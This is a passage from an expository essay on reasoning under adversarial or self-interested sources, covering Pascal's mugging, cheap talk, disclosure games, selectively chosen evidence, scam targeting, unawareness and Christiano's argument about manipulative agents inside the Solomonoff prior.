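| Lives named (N) | P(true) if h/l is always 1 | Expected lives saved | P(true) if h/l is 1,000/N | Expected lives saved |
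|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.000001 |

If the ratio stays at 1, the expected value of paying the man grows in proportion to N, so the listener ought to pay him even while thinking he is almost certainly lying. If the ratio falls as 1/N, the expected value is a millionth of a life whatever number he names, which is too little to justify paying five dollars.

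A suspicious listener may not be safe even if liars like big numbers, because the probabilities of a liar's choices must sum to 1. If h(N)/l(N) equals 1,000/N, then N × h(N) equals 1,000 × l(N) for every N. When both sides are summed over all the numbers anyone might name, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the left-hand side is the average stakes among honest sources. So the ratio can fall in this way only if honest sources control 1,000 lives on average.

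More generally, the average value of paying, weighted by how often the listener hears each number, is q times the average stakes among honest sources. Liars can't change this average. If they name one number more often, paying when she hears it becomes a worse bet, but they name other numbers less often, and paying on those becomes a better bet. If honest sources control 10²⁰ lives on average, there must be at least one number for which paying is worth 10¹¹ expected lives or more, however the liars behave.

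Suppose the chance h that an honest source names 3↑↑↑↑3 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That makes the claim easier to dismiss than it would be if simple numbers got the high priors that Solomonoff induction gives them. Even if every liar names that number, so that l is 1, the claim still has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻¹⁰⁹ makes no noticeable difference to its size. The product would be small only if h were around one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The leverage penalty would make h that small, but it reflects a belief about how rare such power is rather than suspicion of the man in the alley.

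Readers of *Pascal's Mugging* argued over this. One said that a person who could really destroy vast populations would do better to exaggerate a little and ask for six dollars, or ten. He thought that once a number is too big for anyone to check, it no longer matters, and the threat is either overwhelming force or a bluff to ignore. Another replied that if the threat names N people, a listener who gives it only one chance in √N of being true still can't safely dismiss it. If N is 10²⁰, that is one chance in 10¹⁰, or an expected loss of ten billion lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply assumes that the N in the threat has something to do with the number of people at risk.

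### Talk that costs nothing

Someone with real powers may choose his words as strategically as a liar. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a listener can learn from such messages when the sender knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different.

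Here is an example with numbers adapted from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). A roof needs repairs costing $0, $4,000, $8,000 or $12,000, all equally likely, and only the contractor knows which. The owner wants to spend exactly what the roof needs, and the contractor wants him to spend $3,000 more. Both mind large misses more than small ones, so an owner who is unsure spends the average of the amounts he thinks possible.

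Suppose the owner believed any exact figure, and a contractor looking at a sound roof wanted the owner to spend $3,000. If the contractor tells the truth, the owner spends nothing, which is $3,000 less than the contractor wants. If he says $4,000, the owner spends $4,000, which is only $1,000 more than he wants. So the contractor lies, and the owner shouldn't believe exact figures.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the contractor can say only "the roof is sound" or "it needs work", and the owner responds to "it needs work" by spending $8,000, the average of the three remaining amounts. A contractor who finds a sound roof wants the owner to spend $3,000. He tells the truth because $0 is closer to that than $8,000 is. A contractor whose roof needs $4,000 wants $7,000, so he also tells the truth. If the contractor wanted the owner to overspend by $5,000 instead of $3,000, he would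 report damage even to a sound roof, and the owner would learn nothing from the report.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender always reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If the truth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the sender wants 5 more than the listener does, the most informative set of ranges is roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. Each range is 20 wider than the one below it, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. If the difference between what the sender and listener want is 25 or more, only a single range is left.

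The mugger wants the five dollars whether or not he has any powers. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which cheap talk can't convey any information, because a sender who always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question will say whatever gets it. The listener should therefore value the offer as she would have before the mugger spoke, at q times the average number of lives that beings with such powers control. If q is one in a billion and the average is 1,000 lives, the offer is worth a millionth of a life, and he gains nothing by naming a larger number. But this argument doesn't change a belief about the stakes that was already extreme. If she thinks the average is 10²⁰ lives, his offer was worth 10¹¹ lives before he spoke.

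A seller who always wants a sale can still give useful information if he has more than one thing to sell. In an example Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a shop has two goods, each worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to a customer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't care which she buys, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for one picked at random, and telling her which it is raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. She can trust this comparison, but she shouldn't trust him if he says both goods are excellent.

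Comparing reports from rival sources can also help. Suppose two contractors have inspected the roof and each wants some of the work. The owner announces that he will follow their advice if their reports match and hire neither if they differ. A contractor who expects the other to tell the truth can then gain nothing by lying. Such schemes assume there is an outcome bad enough for both sources, which Wolitzky warns isn't always realistic. The scheme also works badly if the contractors talk beforehand, because they can agree to tell the same lie.

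### Evidence the listener can check

Cheap talk is one extreme. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the other, in which a source can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever the source discloses.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. He knows the number and is not allowed to lie, but he can keep quiet or say something vague, such as "at least three". If he keeps quiet, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples could have said so and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best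 to tell them the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. This is surprising because nobody has to force him to disclose it, and he has no competitor who might do so instead.

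The result needs strong assumptions. Disclosure must be free, the buyer must be able to verify it, and she must know both that the seller has the information and what he could have told her. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that the argument fails if she is unsure whether he has the information. Suppose half of all used cars are bad, and 80 per cent of sellers have had their car inspected. Sellers with a good report show it, so the silent ones are the 20 per cent without a report and the 40 per cent with a bad one. A silent seller's car is then bad with probability 5/6. If only 20 per cent of sellers had an inspection, the probability would be 5/9. Silence is still a bad sign, but the buyer can't tell a seller with a bad report from one with no report.

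In the mugging case, the missing disclosure is a demonstration. An Operator of the Seventh Dimension who wanted five dollars could presumably lift the listener's hat without touching it. If 99 out of 100 real Operators would give such a demonstration and no liar could, then a man's failure to give one lowers the odds that he is telling the truth by a factor of 100. This is useful evidence, but it lowers the odds by the same factor whether he claims power over a thousand lives or 3↑↑↑↑3.

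Grossman considers warranties for goods whose quality buyers can't verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows that his car is sound can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns. Grossman shows that a rational buyer will take anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead her. Bostrom's mugger could have offered something similar when he was still promising livres. If he had left a watch worth 15 livres as security for a wallet containing 10, he would have lost 5 by not coming back. Few liars would make that offer, so Pascal could have relied on it without judging whether the man was honest.

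### Evidence that an advocate has selected

People rarely have time to hear everything, so Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those she has seen. Nothing he shows her is false, but she would still be misled if she treated it as a random sample.

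Suppose a gadget is either good, and works in 80 per cent of trials, or poor, and works in 50 per cent. A salesman shows a buyer three successful trials. If he ran only three, this result is (0.8/0.5)³ ≈ 4.1 times as probable with a good gadget as with a poor one. If he ran ten and picked three successes to show, the buyer has learned only that at least three of the ten succeeded. This would happen over 99.99 per cent of the time with a good gadget and 94.5 per cent of the time with a poor one. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06, so she should hardly change her mind.

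Suppose the salesman shows two successes and a failure. If these were a random sample of three trials, they would be almost neutral evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02. But if he picked the best three of ten, only two of the ten trials succeeded, which is about 600 times as probable with a poor gadget as with a good one. When someone can select his best results and still presents a weak case, that is strong evidence against his claim.

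To do these calculations, the buyer needs to know how many trials there were. If she thinks three trials and ten trials are equally likely, three successes have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Milgrom suggests modelling the number of trials as something the buyer can't verify, but doesn't explore the problem. In practice, working out this number is often the hardest part. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. The buyer can assume that a competitor missing from the chart is cheaper, but only if she notices that it is missing.

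The method also applies to arguments. Suppose a skilled advocate can find a respectable argument for 99 per cent of true conclusions and 90 per cent of false ones. If he presents one, the listener should raise her odds that the conclusion is true by only a tenth, even if the same argument in a neutral textbook would have persuaded her. If he presents only a poor argument, she should lower her odds by a factor of ten.

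An advocate's choice of what to present matters only where the listener relies on him. If he gives her a mathematical proof and she can check every step, it doesn't matter that he is paid to convince her. Most practical arguments combine steps she can check with premises she can't, and leave out whatever counts against the conclusion. She can accept the steps and still be suspicious of how he chose the premises.

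### Why a liar may choose an implausible story

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives a reason not to assume that a liar would make his story believable. A listener who assumes this would set l(N) low for absurd claims, and might even give a man some credit for saying something ridiculous, on the grounds that nobody would invent it.

In advance-fee fraud, an email describes a fortune stuck in a foreign bank and promises a share to anyone who helps release it. Once the victim replies, the scammer starts asking for fees. Herley looked at a website that collects these emails. Although many people know the phrase "Nigerian scam" and the scammers could easily have named Switzerland, 51 per cent of the emails placed the money in Nigeria and another 34 per cent placed it elsewhere in West Africa.

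Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes work. Herley therefore treats the scammer as someone with a classification problem. Let d be the fraction of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. Let tp be the true positive rate, the fraction of eventual payers whom he corresponds with, and fp the false positive rate, the fraction of everyone else. His expected profit per person in the population is

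d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C

If he corresponds with everyone, tp and fp are both 1, and he makes money only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

The wording of the email controls tp and fp. Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. Each payer yields $2,000, and each correspondence with someone who doesn't pay costs $20. A plausible email about a Swiss bank brings replies from 90 of the payers and 2 per cent of the others. The scammer earns $180,000 but spends about $400,000 on nearly 20,000 people who never pay, a loss of about $220,000. An absurd email about a Nigerian prince brings replies from only 50 of the payers and 0.1 per cent of the others. He earns $100,000 and spends about $20,000, a profit of about $80,000. The absurd email loses him almost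 half the payers but is more profitable because most of the people it puts off would have replied without ever paying.

This trade-off gets worse for the scammer as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer is fairly good at telling potential victims from everyone else. When one person in ten is a potential victim, he does best by going after 82 per cent of potential victims and 18 per cent of everyone else. When only one in a hundred is, he does best by going after 34 per cent of potential victims and 1.3 per cent of everyone else. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number he catches by a factor of about 24.

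Herley's explanation of the emails is less well supported than his model. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Most of the emails may come from newcomers with little money who copy a familiar script because it is cheap, and who mostly fail. A few scammers with better stories may make most of the profit. Counting emails can't distinguish these explanations. The model also depends on C. If correspondence were free, the scammer would have no reason to put anyone off and should write the most believable email he could.

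Because this strategy can work, the listener can't treat absurdity as a sign of sincerity. A liar may have chosen the absurd story to find people like her. Threatening 3↑↑↑↑3 people is one of the best ways to find the rare person who multiplies any probability by any stakes, because everyone else leaves quickly and the liar wastes little time on them. So l(3↑↑↑↑3) may be quite high, and she should lower her probability accordingly, but l can't exceed 1, which limits how far she should lower it.

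### A prior for adversaries

*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a short forum post, proposes to build suspicion into the prior itself. Its starting point is that people are fairly good at telling an honest opportunity from an attempt to exploit them, but nobody has formalised how they do it. It lists three properties that a prior for such situations should probably have:

- When nobody is trying to exploit the agent, it gives the same results as Solomonoff's universal prior.
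- It severely penalises an attack by a less intelligent adversary, and the penalty grows with the gap in intelligence.
- It can't distinguish an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary from a situation without an adversary.

The post offers no formula that has these properties. Its author claims no expertise and presents the list as tentative.

When there is no adversary, falling back on the universal prior is reasonable for predictions. It does not solve de Blanc's problem for decisions, because the expected utility of an action can be undefined even without an adversary.

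Intelligence also seems the wrong thing to measure. A dull but honest neighbour who warns of a gas leak deserves more belief than a brilliant swindler, and the listener would need to know which of them was an adversary before she could apply the penalty. She can often see, however, whether the source gains from her action regardless of whether the claim is true. Intelligence is also hard to judge in the scammers Herley describes, because they look stupid on purpose, though he notes that the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation.

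The concession about much cleverer adversaries is right in terms of the formula. A perfect imitator says everything an honest source would say, exactly as often, so h equals l and nothing he says can expose him. The listener can still distrust him, because his imitation doesn't change the share of swindlers among people who make such offers. If nine out of ten such people are swindlers, the probability that he is honest stays at one in ten. He can do more damage if he also persuades her that he belongs to a different population, for instance by posing as her bank.

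One commenter on the post argues that the universal prior needs no such supplement. It already includes every computable adversary among its hypotheses, so a reasoner who could use it would allow for lies. But nobody can compute it, the commenter adds, so limited reasoners have to rely on cruder rules and on social institutions, such as the harsh treatment of people who make threats. This is a fair point about prediction, but it doesn't stop the mugging, because the universal prior also gives some weight to honest muggers.

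Another reply proposes that the prior for a bet of expected value X should be O(1/X), meaning that beyond some point it is at most a constant c divided by X. Before other evidence, any such bet is then worth at most c, as in the table's example where h/l falls as 1/N, and the mugger can't get past that limit by naming a bigger number. The listener still has to choose c, and if she sets it above the value of five dollars, the mugger may get paid. The rule also doesn't account for hostile sources, since it lowers the prior of a friend's offer as much as a stranger's. Like the leverage penalty on its own, it doesn't guarantee a finite total over all possible bets.

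If an opponent can imitate honesty perfectly, a listener has to rely on things the opponent can't change by talking. She can look up how often such offers have turned out to be genuine, or ask for collateral worth more than the price. She could also commit in advance not to pay, which would work even if she never found out who was lying.

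## When the source chooses which hypotheses are considered

A source can mislead a listener without lying, by choosing which possibilities she considers. Suppose a herbicide salesman, rather than a disinterested colleague, had warned the conservationist about her moth. Spraying the cactus is worth 5 on her scale and releasing the moth is worth 8.9, so she plans to release it. The salesman remarks that the moth might become a pest. She gives this a probability of 10 per cent, which we can suppose is correct. The expected value of releasing the moth drops to 8.9 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1, or about 4, so she buys the spray.

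But the spray has a one in ten chance of poisoning a stream, an outcome worth −20. The salesman knows this, but she has never thought of it. The actual expected value of spraying is 5 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 2.5, so she would have chosen better if he had said nothing. A more careful estimate of the pest risk wouldn't have helped her, because her estimate was already correct.

### What a warning reveals about the person who gives it

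Reverse Bayesianism requires the listener to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses when she learns of a new one. This is reasonable if she comes across the new hypothesis by accident. But if somebody with an interest in her decision tells her about it, his choice to speak is also evidence, and it may favour one old hypothesis over another.

Say a homeowner wants built-in shelves and thinks a contractor's cost is equally likely to be $99 or $199 a shelf. The contractor mentions that some walls need reinforcing, which brings the cost to $299. If she had read this in a magazine, she might have given each of the three costs a probability of one third. But suppose contractors with a cost of $99 mention reinforcement 20 per cent of the time, those with a cost of $199 do 60 per cent of the time, and those with a cost of $299 always do. By Bayes' rule, the three probabilities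 become 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9. A cost of $199 is now three times as probable as a cost of $99, though the two were equally probable before the contractor spoke.

The homeowner can still use reverse Bayesianism first, to work out what she would have believed after reading the magazine, and then condition on the contractor's remark. Steele and Stefánsson objected to dividing awareness growth into two stages because nothing happens between them to justify the second, but here the second stage is justified because the contractor could have kept quiet.

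### Who tells the buyer about costs

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, work out which contractors would tell a buyer about possible costs she hasn't considered. In their model, the contractor knows his own cost and, whatever it is, all the other possible costs. He can tell the buyer about any of them, but he can't make any up. She then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a total payment, and he picks the one that earns him the most or walks away.

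In an example with invented shelf values, the first shelf is worth $775 to the homeowner and each further shelf $50 less than the one before. If she has thought only of costs of $99 and $199 per shelf and finds them equally likely, her best menu is 14 shelves for $2,400 or 10 shelves for $2,000. The $199 contractor takes the smaller job and makes $10. The $99 contractor takes the larger one and makes $1,014. She has to leave him at least $1,010 because he could make that much by pretending to be expensive and taking the smaller job. Economists call his profit an information rent. A $299 contractor would lose money on either job, so he gets no work unless he tells her that such costs exist.

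Suppose she hears about the $299 cost and gives each cost a probability of one third. Her best menu now includes 6 shelves for $1,800. The other two jobs stay the same size, but the payments for them rise to $2,600 and $3,000. The number of shelves she wants from the $199 contractor depends on how probable he is compared with the $99 one, and reverse Bayesianism keeps that ratio fixed. Both of the cheaper contractors now earn $600 more for the same work, so they also want her to know about walls that they won't have to reinforce. Francetich and Schipper explain that an even more expensive type makes the original two look better.

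Since all three contractors would speak, she learns nothing from the warning about which one she has hired. Whether she gains depends on how common the new cost actually is. She pays a cheaper contractor $600 more, but an expensive one will now build her shelves worth $3,900 for $1,800, when she would otherwise have had none. If a third of contractors are expensive, she gains $300 on average. If only a tenth are, but she still believes a third are, she loses $330 on average.

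Now suppose she has thought of costs of $199 and $299 but not of $99. Her best menu is 12 shelves for $3,200 or 8 for $2,400. A $99 contractor takes the larger job and makes $2,012. If he told her that costs could be as low as $99, she would offer the three-job menu and he would make $1,614. Contractors with the other two costs would also earn less, so nobody tells her. Francetich and Schipper prove this generally for a buyer who is unaware only of low costs. She can't infer anything from the silence either, because she can't wonder why nobody has mentioned a cost she has never thought of.

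With more than three possible costs, a contractor may have reason to keep quiet about high ones too. If he tells the buyer about them, the buyer may concentrate on expensive contractors and stop offering a contract designed for the contractor who spoke up. He then has to take one designed for somebody else, which may pay less than he would have earned by saying nothing.

Francetich and Schipper recognise that reverse Bayesianism can conflict with what a warning reveals, so they apply it only to costs that the buyer can't rule out. If she concludes that a $99 contractor would never have spoken, she can drop him and keep the probability ratios among the rest. This restriction handles contractors who would never give the warning, but not those who would give it less often. In the example where $99 contractors mention reinforcement 20 per cent of the time, the restricted rule still makes them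 as probable as $199 contractors, when they should be a third as probable. Francetich and Schipper also give every contractor the same knowledge so that they can study incentives alone. Their model therefore leaves out a common clue, which is that a contractor who has reinforced many walls is more likely to think of mentioning reinforcement.

They also assume what they call wariness, which requires the buyer to give some probability to the most extreme new cost she has heard of. Otherwise she could dismiss the warning, and a $299 contractor would gain nothing by warning her. They don't require her to give some probability to *every* new cost, because then she could never rule any out, even when the contractor's incentives showed that she should.

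Wariness is a mild requirement for the homeowner buying shelves. If she gives the $299 cost a probability below about 17 per cent, she does best to leave the old menu as it was, so a small probability does her no harm. Wariness would be dangerous in the mugging case, because the stranger can always name a larger number. He can also invent his Operator, whereas the contractor can only point out costs that exist.

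### Silence about evidence the listener has never heard of

Grossman's buyer could infer that a silent seller's box was empty because she knew he could have told her how many apples were in it. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that this inference can fail when the buyer is unaware of something the seller could have disclosed. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) applies the idea to product ratings. If a buyer doesn't know a rating exists, its absence doesn't change her beliefs, so any seller with a below-average rating prefers to hide it.

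Suppose one used car in five has flood damage. A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a flooded one $4,000, so the average car is worth $8,800. If she knows that sellers can get a free certificate showing that a car has never been flooded, she will pay only $4,000 for a car without one. If she has never heard of the certificate, she will pay $8,800 for a flooded car. The seller of a sound car would gladly tell her about it, but she may meet the seller of a flooded car first.

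Heifetz and colleagues assume that players are cautious and never completely dismiss an action that the other side might sensibly take. They quote a reviewer who thought caution was even more natural under unawareness, because other people may have reasons that a player can't yet see. But a buyer can only assume the worst about a seller's silence, as Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers do, if she knows what the worst could be. If she tried to be cautious by lowering her offer for every certificate that might exist, she would never buy a car.

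Aware customers don't necessarily protect unaware ones. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a monopolist that sells to both, and find that it becomes less likely to disclose information as the share of unaware customers grows. More precise targeting leads to more disclosure, because the firm can then inform the aware customers without informing the rest. They suggest that a regulator may want to mandate disclosure, which requires the regulator to know what the firm is hiding.

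In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2017) tested the prediction on 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. In each of 16 rounds, the computer paired participants at random as sellers and buyers. For the first 15 rounds, the seller had an imaginary good of quality 2 or 3. The seller could tell the buyer the exact quality or say "2 or 3", but the statement had to include the true quality. The buyer then bought between one and four units. The seller earned $4 for each unit, and the buyer earned the most by buying two units if the quality was 2 and three if it was 3.

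In the last round, the good also had a feature, either a or b. Feature a made quality 2 worse and quality 3 better, so the buyer's best purchase was one unit if the quality was 2 and four units if it was 3. With feature b, the best purchases were still two and three units. In half the sessions, both players learned about the feature. In the other half, only the seller did, and the buyer found out only if the seller mentioned it.

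The seller has most reason to keep quiet when he has quality 2 with feature a. A buyer who thinks it is ordinary quality 2 will buy two units instead of one, which doubles his earnings from $4 to $8 and cuts hers from $14 to $8. According to the theory, his silence should always deceive a buyer who doesn't know about the feature and never deceive one who does.

This combination came up in 58 of the 189 pairs. The full truth came out in 15 of 35 cases (43 per cent) when the buyer knew about the feature, and in 5 of 23 (22 per cent) when she didn't. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Even buyers who knew about the feature did far worse than the theory predicts.

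A later version of the study, which also had Chinese participants, gives a reason to doubt the explanation as well. In the theory, buyers lose because sellers cleverly keep quiet about the feature. Li and Schipper (2025) again report results that fit the prediction, but on closer examination the difference came from buyers who became confused when sellers naively told them about it. The screens in Li and Schipper's (2025) *Online Appendix for “Disclosure under Unawareness”* show that in one version, buyers who had just learned of the feature also saw a reminder that the seller's message had to contain the true quality. The confusion suggests that people may handle a new possibility badly even if everything they hear about it is true.

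### Explanations fitted to known facts

A source can also influence a listener who already has all the data, by suggesting how to interpret it. In the theory of Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, a persuader offers a model, meaning an account of how probable the known data would be under each hypothesis. The listener adopts whichever model makes the data most probable, given her prior, and then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as if that model were true. The quantity she compares is the model's fit:

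fit = Σ prior(hypothesis) × P(data given hypothesis, according to the model)

For example, an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a fund manager is skilled. Everybody can see that he did worse than the market for two years and then beat it for three. Suppose the years are in fact independent, and a skilled manager beats the market 60 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 50 per cent. The table compares this true model with three others that somebody might offer her.

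| Model | P(record if skilled) | P(record if unskilled) | Fit | Belief that he is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The years are independent (true) | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 22% |
| He changed his strategy after two years, and since then only skill has guaranteed success | 1 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Only a skilled manager could have had exactly this record | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Market conditions made this record inevitable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

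If she has heard only the true model, a salesman can make her certain that the manager is skilled by offering the third model, which fits about six times better than the true one. He can't do this if she has also heard about the change of strategy, because that explanation fits even better than the third model.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main point is that models with a better fit move beliefs less. The table shows why. No model can give the record a probability above 1, so Bayes' rule gives

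posterior ≤ prior / fit

With a fit of 0.30, her belief can't rise above 0.20/0.30, or 67 per cent, and with a fit of 1 it can't change at all. A persuader therefore wants a model that fits just well enough to beat the alternatives.

Someone who knows the true model is most at risk of being misled when that model gives the data a low probability, as true models of chance events often do. For example, any exact record of ten independent years with even odds has a probability of about one in a thousand, even if nothing unusual happened. A longer record should help the investor judge the manager, but it also gives the salesman more room to invent a story that fits the record better than the truth does.

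Persuaders do even better if they can speak to people privately. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) explain in the working paper that the trade-off between how well a story fits the data and how far it moves beliefs depends on the listener, so a persuader gains by telling different people different stories. Making him explain himself before the data come in may not be safer if he can offer several models. Aina studies this case, in which the listener later adopts the model that best fits what she sees.

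Suppose a voter thinks it 50 per cent likely that most people support a politician. Before the election, he tells her that an honest count would give the right result 90 per cent of the time. He adds that a corrupt establishment would always make a popular candidate lose, but would let an unpopular one win 80 per cent of the time. If he wins, that result had a probability of 0.5 under the honest model and 0.4 under the corrupt one, so she adopts the honest model and her belief in his popularity rises to 90 per cent. If he loses, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so she adopts the corrupt model and her belief rises to 83 per cent. With a single coherent set of probabilities, if one result raised her belief, the other would have to lower it.

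### What the defences cost

The conservationist could have asked a rival of the herbicide salesman about the spray. People with opposite interests tend to bring up different possibilities, and each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Asking more people doesn't help if they share an interest, as the three contractors did in keeping quiet about low costs. A second source also gives the listener a longer list of possibilities, and people tend to judge a possibility more probable when a description spells it out.

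Competition between sources is less effective at correcting misleading explanations than at supplying missing facts. Rivals try to offer explanations that fit the data better, and as Schwartzstein and Sunderam show, this tends to keep the data from changing beliefs. If the investor hears that market conditions made the record inevitable, her belief returns to 20 per cent. That is close to the correct 22 per cent only because this record contained little information. If the record should have raised her belief to 80 per cent, the same explanation would still have left it at 20.

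A buyer with several bidders can pay them to share what they know. Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) proposes an auction in which the lowest bidder gets the job at the second-lowest price. Before the auction is settled, a mediator reports all the possibilities revealed by the bids to the bidders, who can then revise their bids. This repeats until nobody wants to add anything. The buyer may also have to compensate bidders who revealed new possibilities. She needs bidders who know different things, and outside the model she would also need a way to check their claims, since paying people for new possibilities encourages them to make some up. Francetich and Schipper describe another proposal, in which a neutral arbitrator deals with design flaws. It works only if everyone can verify the flaws afterwards, and in practice the parties often disagree.

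The investor can protect herself without consulting anyone by giving an explanation a lower prior probability if it was fitted to the data. Suppose the salesman could have told an equally good story about any of the 32 possible five-year records. Before seeing the record, she would have given such stories a total probability of 10 per cent and the independent model 90 per cent. The story she heard gets a thirty-second of that 10 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent. When she multiplies each model's prior by its fit to the record, the independent model comes out about 30 times as probable as the story. Her belief that the manager is skilled then rises from about 22 per cent to 23 per cent, instead of to 67 per cent.

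To apply this penalty, the investor has to guess how many other stories the salesman could have told, much as Milgrom's buyer has to guess how many trials the seller ran. The penalty also counts against true explanations found late. The food inspector thought of contaminated strips only after all five dishes had tested positive, and she may have been right. Evidence that nobody used to construct a late explanation can restore its probability. The manager's story would deserve more belief if he had announced the new strategy at the time, or if he went on to beat the market for several more years. The investor then has to find the announcement or wait for the results, and by then the opportunity may be gone.

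### Agents inside the prior

Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so nobody can choose which ones the listener considers, and it gives a hypothesis a lower prior probability when added detail makes it longer. These features seem to avoid the problems above, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that agents with an interest in the listener's decisions could influence the prior from inside the hypotheses it includes. Mark Xu developed the argument in 2020.

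Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings may evolve. A hypothesis about the listener's observations can consist of the laws of such a universe and an instruction to read a string of symbols from a particular place in it. Suppose the beings work out that reasoners elsewhere use this prior. They could use that place to write correct predictions of what the listener will see, until she faces a decision they care about, and then write a false one. The hypothesis would fit all her past data. It wouldn't need extra bits to specify the false prediction, because the beings' decision to make it already follows from the laws of their universe.

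Whether this hypothesis matters depends on how long it is compared with the ordinary one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws of either universe take 500 bits to specify. The ordinary hypothesis needs another 300 bits to locate the listener in our universe, for a total of 800. The beings' hypothesis needs 50 bits to specify where they write, plus enough bits to single out this listener from all those they might try to influence. If that also takes 300 bits, the total is 850 and their hypothesis is 2⁵⁰ times less probable than the ordinary one. If they can do it in 200 bits by concentrating on people who face important decisions, the total is 750 and their hypothesis is 2⁵⁰ times more probable. Nobody knows the real figures, and a difference of a hundred bits could change which hypothesis is more probable.

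One objection is that the beings couldn't predict exactly how the listener would respond, since no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, though a good approximation might be enough. Another is that real reasoners have limited computing power and can't search through simulated universes. A prior that penalised long running times would make the beings' hypothesis much less probable, but it would also make ordinary physics less probable if simulating our own universe takes as long.

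Later writers have questioned whether the prior is at fault. If simple laws make it likely that interested beings produce the listener's experiences, a reasoner who accepts the prior should accept that conclusion, as she would any other surprising consequence of her assumptions. On this view, the argument is a version of the familiar worry that we might be living in a simulation. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that description length is the right measure of probability, but she would then need another measure and would have to ask who could influence it.

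## Deciding by a fixed policy instead of case by case

The beings in Christiano's argument would write false predictions only if they expected reasoners elsewhere to act on them. Ordinary muggers also go where they expect to succeed, so a listener's habits affect how many claims she hears and how many of those are false. She overlooks this effect if she judges each payment separately. She can instead judge a policy, a rule fixed in advance for a class of cases, by its results over the class.

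Suppose strangers ask her for five dollars to get to a hospital. In an ordinary year ten people ask and one of them really needs to go. She values helping that person at $200, so each payment has an expected value of $20 and costs $5. She pays everyone, and over the year she gives away $50 to do $200 worth of good.

Then word gets around that she pays. Now 1,000 people a year ask, which costs her $5,000, but still only one of them needs the hospital. If she still assumes that one in ten is honest, each payment looks as worthwhile as before. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* similarly argued that if he took very unlikely threats seriously, anybody could control him with a few unfounded assertions about big numbers, and sooner or later everybody would know it.

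A more careful listener would notice that only one claimant in a thousand is honest, value each payment at 20 cents, and stop paying. But good estimates don't fully protect her. She pays as long as a payment is worth more than five dollars, and more claimants arrive. Once 40 people a year are asking, a payment is worth exactly five dollars, and she gives away $200 to do $200 worth of good. She gains nothing overall, even though she has judged every case correctly. She would do better with a rule that is less useful to liars, such as giving people a bus ticket to the hospital instead of cash.

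### The same rule with unlimited stakes

The liars make the rule more expensive, but they don't reduce the good it does, because someone who pays everybody still reaches all the honest claimants. Let r be the expected number of honest claimants a year, V the value of paying one of them, and n the total number of claimants. Then

value of the rule per year = r × V − 5 × n

with V in dollars. With r = 1, V = 200 and n = 1,000, the rule loses $4,800 a year.

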